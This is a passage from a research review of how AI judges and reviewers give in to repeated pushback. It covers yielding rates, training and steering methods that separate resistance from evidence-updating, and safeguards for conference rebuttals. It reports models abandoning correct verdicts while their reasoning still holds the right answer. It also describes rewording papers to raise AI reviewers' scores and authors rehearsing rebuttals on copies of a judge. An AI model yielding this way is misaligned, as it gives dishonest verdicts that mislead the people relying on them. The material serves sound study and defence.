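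On the factual questions, four commercial models had yielded in 25% to 51% of conversations by the fifth turn and in 65% to 97% by the twenty-fifth. These figures include a few cases in which the model didn't have the right answer to begin with. On stereotypes, the range rose from 0–41% to 20–62%.

The researchers also varied how the user argued with DeepSeek V4 Pro about the factual questions. When the user followed a fixed script, the model yielded by turn five in 20% of conversations. This rose to 33% when the user adapted its messages but used only the same four strategies, and to 50% when it had a wider choice of strategies. Adapting to the model's replies and having more ways to argue both seem to make the model more likely to yield.

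These rates could only rise with time, because each conversation ended as soon as the model yielded. The AI grader's mistakes would also accumulate. If it wrongly recorded the model as yielding on 1% of turns, a model that never yielded would appear to have done so in 22% of 25-turn conversations. Models can also return to their original verdict. Dutta and Moharir challenged 59 verdicts three times, first with doubt, then with authority and finally with evidence. The share that differed from the original was 10% after the first challenge, 39% after the second and 19% after the third, while 46% differed at some point. The messages sometimes favoured the judge's original choice, which may explain part of the recovery. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the final verdict would miss more than half of the judgements that had changed.

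Gemini 3.1 Pro's steadiness depended heavily on the setting. It was among the steadiest judges in *Jagged Judges*, but in Tang and colleagues' factual conversations it had yielded in 93% of cases by the tenth turn. How a model behaves as a chat assistant is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave as a judge.

A model can yield without being persuaded. Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models when they gave in. In 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position, which looks more like compliance than a change of assessment. The models' positions weakened after 44% of turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20% of turns that used arguments presented as logic. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering.

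#### Asking again without expressing doubt

If expressing doubt can eventually change a judge's verdict, simply repeating the question might too. Tran (2026) tested this in *Not One Belief*, using short factual questions and small open models. Qwen2.5 7B gave 81 wrong answers that it kept when the question was repeated once. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected only two of them, while supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Tran asked for brief answers, which left the model little room to find its own mistakes. But the result suggests that repetition alone needn't change a model's answers much, and that an evaluator should be able to distinguish the effect of doubt from that of repetition.

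*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that three small models yielded more often when a user stated an opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. When the pushback named no answer, one model yielded in 11% of cases and another in 39%. Even among small models, the effect of such pushback varies too much for one figure to describe AI judges in general.

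### Repeated attempts on whole papers

No published study seems to have sent an AI reviewer repeated rebuttals about the same paper. Wang and colleagues stopped after one rebuttal. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed the paper between rounds.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) had models reword papers up to three times and measured the effect on AI reviewers' scores. Under the standard instructions, Claude Opus 4.8's rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.29 points after one round and 0.41 after two, and the third round added little. GPT-5.5's rewriting raised them by only 0.08 points over three rounds. Some reviewers' scores kept rising, while others levelled off or partly fell back. Extra rounds of rewording sometimes raised scores without any new science, but not reliably.

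In the simulation by Li and colleagues, authors could revise rejected papers and submit them again. The AI reviewers had accepted all the machine-written papers by the third round, but after six rounds they had still not accepted 5% of the human-written ones. Better text and repeated chances may each explain some of this success. A paper with a 30% chance of acceptance on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of getting in at least once in five attempts, even if nobody improves it. A judge that ignores an author's insistence would still reward persistence if the author could ask for a new score and keep the best one.

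## Reducing unsupported yielding without making the judge ignore evidence

Telling an AI judge to stand firm is the simplest way to keep it from giving in to insistent authors, but it may also make the judge less responsive to evidence. When Shapira and colleagues told frontier models not to be overly agreeable with users, the models that deferred less to users also tended to follow reliable sources less. Training can have the same side effect, sometimes enough to cancel out the benefit.

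### When training rewards only firmness

Ma and colleagues measured both effects in four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The models answered questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts and algebra, and judged whether claims were true. After each answer, the researchers sent either a pressure message, which named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", or an evidence message, which was a reference note supporting the right answer.

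The yielding rate is the share of right answers that a model abandoned under pressure, and the updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrected after reading the note. Before training, average yielding ranged from 17% for Qwen3 to 74% for Llama 3.2, while average updating was between 54% and 64%. When the researchers presented the same note as the user's own opinion, updating fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. A judge may likewise discount good evidence because it comes from the author.

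The researchers then trained the models on pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. In the anti-pressure pairs, the better reply always kept a correct answer when the user pushed back. On the true-or-false claims, this training cut Llama 3.1's yielding by 32.9 points. It also cut updating by 53.7 points when the note had no named source and by 48.9 points when the note was presented as the user's opinion.

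Before training, Llama 3.1 judged about 63% of a separate set of these claims correctly, with a yielding rate of 91% and an updating rate of 80%. Suppose those rates also held for the test claims, and that 100 verdicts are challenged, the 63 right ones with pressure and the 37 wrong ones with evidence. The untrained model would keep five or six right verdicts and correct about 30 wrong ones, ending with about 35 right. The trained model would keep 26 and correct 10, ending with 36 right. Training would have replaced one kind of error with the other and left accuracy almost unchanged, even before counting a 7-point drop in the accuracy of the model's first answers.

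That was one of the worst cases. Anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, at least one of the two updating rates also fell, sometimes by only a point or two. On obscure facts, Llama 3.1 improved on both measures. Qwen3, which had yielded least before the training, yielded more on all four datasets afterward, so a judge that is already fairly firm may not benefit from it.

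Adding training pairs that rewarded updating helped. On the true-or-false claims, joint training cut Llama 3.1's yielding by 26.4 points. Updating rose by about 1 point with the plain note and by almost 10 with the user's version. But in seven of the 16 combinations, one measure still improved while another got worse.

Yang and Yeung (2026) suggest in *Resist, Update, Reject* that this happens because training of this kind typically teaches a model to resist bare assertions and accept testimony that comes with a reason, but the correct response in the examples never depends on whether the testimony is reliable. They trained Qwen2.5 7B this way several times, giving the examples of accepting testimony more weight each time. They then tested the model on a reliable source and on a source that was right only half the time.

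| Weight on accepting testimony | Followed the reliable source | Rejected the coin-toss source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |
| No training | 67% | 52% |

No weight produced a model that could tell the two sources apart well. The untrained model combined the two abilities better than any trained model did, so training had removed some of the model's original ability to tell the sources apart.

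### Why the two behaviours are hard to separate

Ma and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by estimating how strongly each neuron and attention head (a component that carries information between words) pushed a model towards the right or wrong answer, first under pressure and then with evidence. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that most influenced yielding were also among the 50 that most influenced updating, depending on the model. Two random selections would share almost none. Pressure and evidence also changed the models' internal activity in similar directions on average, with cosines from 0.40 to 0.84, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction.

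Some overlap is expected because both messages lead the model to choose between the same two answers. Components that help produce any answer could rank highly in both lists, and in three of the four models the influential neurons were most concentrated in the final layer. The overlap explains why a crude intervention affects both behaviours, but it doesn't prove that the two can't be separated.

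To separate them, the researchers tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it answers. They first removed the part that the two directions shared:

separated yielding direction = yielding direction − its projection onto the updating direction

They did the same for the updating direction. A setting counted as selective if both updating rates rose and yielding didn't. Separating the directions increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36.

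Even this modest gain is uncertain, because the test had only 120 questions. Llama 3.1's best setting lowered yielding by 9.4 points, or about five fewer right answers abandoned. It raised the updating rate by 4.5 points after the plain note (about three more corrections) and by 1.5 points after the user's version (about one more). With 36 settings to choose from, some would probably look selective by chance.

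*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later reported another discouraging comparison. Five open models answered questions and then received unsupported claims and factual notes. Each model's score was how often it followed the notes minus how often it followed the claims. The average score was 23 points with no intervention and 26 with the separated directions. A prompt that explained the difference between supplied information and unsupported claims raised it to 45.

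The prompt's success suggests that wording matters, since it told the model what to accept as well as what to resist, while Shapira and colleagues' instructions mentioned only the user. Adding such a prompt is an easy first step for an AI judge, but how much it helps varies. When Yang and Yeung explained to Qwen2.5 7B which sources to follow and which to resist, the share of bare assertions it resisted rose only from 16% to 23%.

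He, Xu and colleagues did better still, at 54 points. Their method has the model mark the claims and the information in a message, then reduces its attention to the claims and increases its attention to the information. This requires access to the model's internals. The test also counted the supplied information as correct even when the researchers had deliberately made it false. A judge tuned this way could become more responsive to invented results in a rebuttal.

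### Training for both behaviours

Mohsin and colleagues replaced the usual single training score with five parts. For each question, they prepared two opposing sets of evidence and recorded how the model answered from each without pressure. They then added an authority's opinion and scored the new answers roughly as follows, with a to e as fixed weights:

reward = a × factual correctness + b × fidelity to the evidence + c × resistance to pressure + d × taking the position the evidence supports − e × empty agreement

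The resistance part rewards the model for staying close to the answer it gave when it saw the same evidence without pressure. When the evidence changes, so does the reference answer, so a model can't earn the full reward by always repeating itself. The correctness part applies only to mathematics and physics questions. A separate language model produces most of the scores by classifying whether one text implies or contradicts another.

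The parts seem to have different effects. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B without the resistance part, its drift under pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the contrast between its answers to opposing evidence barely changed. When they left out the part for taking the supported position, that contrast fell from 0.42 to 0.24 and drift barely changed. An initial stage that only taught models to imitate their unpressured answers reportedly made them much less sensitive to evidence. The size of that loss is unclear because the published values are negative, and the measure, as defined, can't go below zero.

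On a separate sycophancy benchmark, the training lowered the sycophancy rate by 16 or 17 points in five models when a user had suggested a wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, which is still high. The test most similar to judging measured how much more favourably a model treated a text when the user claimed to own it. This gap shrank by 2 to 7 points, but it is a bias in a first assessment, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge would respond to a rebuttal.

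The evidence that the models still updated properly is weaker, because the outside benchmark tested only their resistance. It comes from the researchers' own measures, which use the same classifier as the training, so the models may partly have learned to score well on that classifier.

Yang and Yeung's solution was to include reliability in the training examples. On a question with two possible answers, a source contradicts the model and states how often it is right. By Bayes' rule, the model should switch only if the source's reliability, r, is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer, p:

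odds that the first answer is right = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

These odds fall below 1 when r is greater than p. A model that is 70% confident should therefore change its answer when a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees, but a model that is 80% confident should not. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on pairs of replies in which the better one followed this rule.

The share of correct decisions rose from 64% to an average of 84% across three training runs, and the model required more reliable sources when it was more confident. The reliability it required was about 10 points too high, so it changed its answer slightly too rarely. The method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B. When the model was trained to imitate correct replies without worse ones for comparison, only 50% of its decisions were correct.

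All the questions were synthetic, and none involved judging someone's work. A real rebuttal doesn't come with an accuracy rate, and an author who supplied one might not be truthful. When an independent audit contradicted the source's description of its own reliability, the model followed the audit 25% of the time after training, down from 46% before. An AI judge trained this way might be easier to fool with an impressive claim about the author's expertise.

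### Changing what the judge sees and decides

A conference that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it like this, but it can choose a different model. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), models received correct student solutions to engineering problems, each with a message from the student saying the solution was wrong. The share they still confirmed as correct ranged from 46.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 98.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. Some failures came from models that couldn't solve the problem themselves. A judge that approved everything would get a perfect score, so an evaluator also needs to know how well each model finds real errors.

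The conference can also change the procedure. Nobody seems to have tested any of the following safeguards on authors' rebuttals to an AI reviewer.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh judge compares review and rebuttal | Tests on factual questions; related results in fact-checking | Another judge has to read the paper | Rulings change when the two texts swap places |
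| A ruling on each criticism before any new score | Related results in fact-checking | One ruling for every disputed criticism | Empty rebuttals often count as partial answers |
| Naming the new evidence behind a change | Reasonable but untested | Small, but the judge may overlook reasons that are hard to quote | Rulings stay the same without the named passage |
| Checking the rebuttal's factual claims | Reasonable but untested on rebuttals | Access to code and data, and time to check them | Deliberately planted false results pass |
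| A limit on turns | Reasonable but untested | Authors have less chance to clear up misunderstandings | The first empty message already raises scores |
| Referral to a person when judges disagree | Disagreement predicts unstable verdicts; referral itself is untested | Reviewers' time | Empty rebuttals win unanimous approval |

An evaluator should test each safeguard with both the empty and the strong rebuttal from Section 2. If the safeguard keeps the judge from revising its assessment after either rebuttal, it has only made the judge harder to persuade.

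#### A fresh judge and separate rulings

In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models were better at telling right challenges from wrong ones when they compared both arguments side by side in a new conversation. A fact-checking study offers some support for using a new conversation. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four AI judges 150 claims whose evidence pointed both ways. The judges could answer "conflicting" and were told not to pick a side in such cases, but they still picked one for 21% to 48% of the claims. When Xu asked two of the judges in a new conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, they recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

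For a rebuttal, the fresh judge should see the paper, one criticism and the author's reply to it, and decide whether the reply answers the criticism. It shouldn't see the old score or the author's request for a new one. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers a score and examined how their written reasons changed. When the score corrected a rating that had been too low, the review tended to emphasise strengths more and weaknesses less. A judge that sees the old or requested score may therefore write reasons to fit it.

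*DIAGPaper* (2026) describes a system that rules on criticisms one at a time. A model playing the author uses the full paper to challenge each criticism, and a model playing the reviewer responds. They stop when the author has given a well-supported answer that the reviewer can't counter, when both agree that the criticism is partly valid, or after three rounds if support remains too low. Both sides are models, so the system doesn't show how a judge would respond to a human author who keeps objecting.

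Breaking a decision into parts can also introduce a new error. When Xu had judges break down the evidence before ruling, they picked a side less often on two-sided claims, but partly because they had begun to call one-sided evidence conflicting. A judge assessing a rebuttal could make a similar mistake by ruling that an empty reply "partly answers" a sound criticism. If every such ruling raises the score, an author could gain by disputing every criticism.

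Claude Opus 5.5 typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper in Guo's study. Ruling on all of them would take a lot of work, so the conference would do better to rule only on those that the author disputes and that could affect the score.

#### Naming and checking the evidence

A judge could be required to quote the new evidence that persuaded it whenever it changes its assessment. It might still decide to yield first and find a reason afterwards. Dutta and Moharir found that when judges reversed a verdict, their new justification often had little in common with the old one, and suggest that the judges were rationalising. But a judge that had discovered a real mistake would also write a different justification. A better test is to delete the quoted passage and ask a fresh copy of the judge to rule again, since the ruling should change if the passage mattered.

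The rule has to allow reasons other than new numbers for raising a score. In the invented dispute about mislabelled pictures, the author's argument about checked labels could be a good reason, as could a comparison in the appendix that the reviewer had missed.

Quoted evidence can still be false. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) warns that models trained directly on past papers and author responses often make up experimental results. A conference could adapt the procedure in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which looks for errors in AI-written versions of existing papers. In that procedure, GPT-5.4 extracts every checkable claim and labels it as supported by the original paper, contradicted by it or neither. A coding agent then rechecks each apparent contradiction against the original's source files, code, figures and tables, which removes some false alarms.

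This would catch an author who misdescribes her own paper. A new experiment is harder to check because it isn't in the paper, so a false result could end up in the "neither" category. The checker would need the experiment's code and output files, and ideally enough time to run it again. An honest author with private data might be unable to provide these files. The conference would have to decide in advance whether an unverified result can raise a score.

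The criticisms need checking too. AAAI's AI reviewer checked its own draft for unsubstantiated claims, but respondents to Biswas and colleagues' survey still thought it somewhat more prone to technical errors than human reviewers, so authors still need a chance to respond after a self-check.

#### Limiting turns and involving a person

The case for a turn limit comes mainly from *Jagged Judges*, in which the adaptive persuader kept reversing more verdicts as the conversation went on. But some of its success may have come from new arguments, and a strict limit would block good reasons along with repetition. One compromise is to allow one reply to each criticism, plus an answer to any question the judge asks. After that, the judge would reconsider its ruling only if a message contained a new fact or argument.

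A limit can't help if the judge yields to the first message, as the AI reviewers did in Wang and colleagues' test. It also doesn't stop an author from practising on a copy of the judge and sending only the version that worked.

Wang and colleagues recommend involving people when findings are contentious. Disagreement among judges is a useful trigger for human review, because verdicts on disputed items are less stable under pressure, but it misses cases in which all the judges make the same mistake. If three judges each yield to 20% of empty rebuttals and their errors are independent, all three will yield to only 0.8% of them. If they always yield to the same rebuttals, the figure is 20%, and none of those cases will reach a person. AI reviewers' errors are correlated, so the true figure is probably in between. A conference should therefore also send a random sample of unanimous decisions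 to a person.

### Two rebuttals to the same review

A round with all these safeguards might work as follows for the invented paper. The AI reviewer's only criticism is that the paper doesn't compare the new method with the simplest existing one. It scores the paper ten times and gives eight 5s and two 6s, so its score before the rebuttal is 5. Before it sees the reply, it writes down that a comparison on the same test set would answer the criticism if the difference is larger than the variation between runs.

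In the first version, the author runs the baseline. She reports that the baseline catches 74% of the planted errors and her method catches 81%, averaged over five runs on the full test set, and she attaches the code and output files. A checker recalculates both percentages from the files and confirms that both methods were tested on the same pictures. It also reads the code to make sure she hasn't given the baseline poor settings. It can't tell whether she ran the comparison many times and reported the best result.

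A fresh judge then reads the paper, the criticism and the reply, without seeing the 5. It rules that the reply answers the criticism, and it quotes the sentence with the two percentages. When the conference removes that sentence, another copy of the judge rules that the criticism stands, so the ruling seems to depend on the percentages. Two judges from other developers also find the criticism answered, so no referral is needed. The AI reviewer then scores the paper again after seeing the ruling. It gives a 6 in nine of ten attempts, and the conference records a 6 along with the quoted sentence.

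In the second version, the author replies that her evaluation is already comprehensive and the comparison is unnecessary. The checker searches the paper and its appendix in case the reviewer missed something. It finds comparisons with four other methods but not with the simple baseline. The fresh judge rules that the criticism stands.

One of the other two judges instead rates the criticism as partly answered and quotes the passage about the four other methods. Because the judges disagree, the case goes to the area chair, who reads the criticism, the reply and the quoted passage. The area chair upholds the criticism because the passage was already in the paper when the reviewer asked for the baseline and doesn't supply the missing comparison.

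The author writes again to say that the evaluation is comprehensive and that she is disappointed by the ruling. A comparison with her first message shows no new fact or argument, so the ruling stays closed and the AI reviewer's score remains 5, without a rescore. If the conference had asked for one new score just because she objected, she would have had about a one-in-five chance of getting a 6 through random variation alone.
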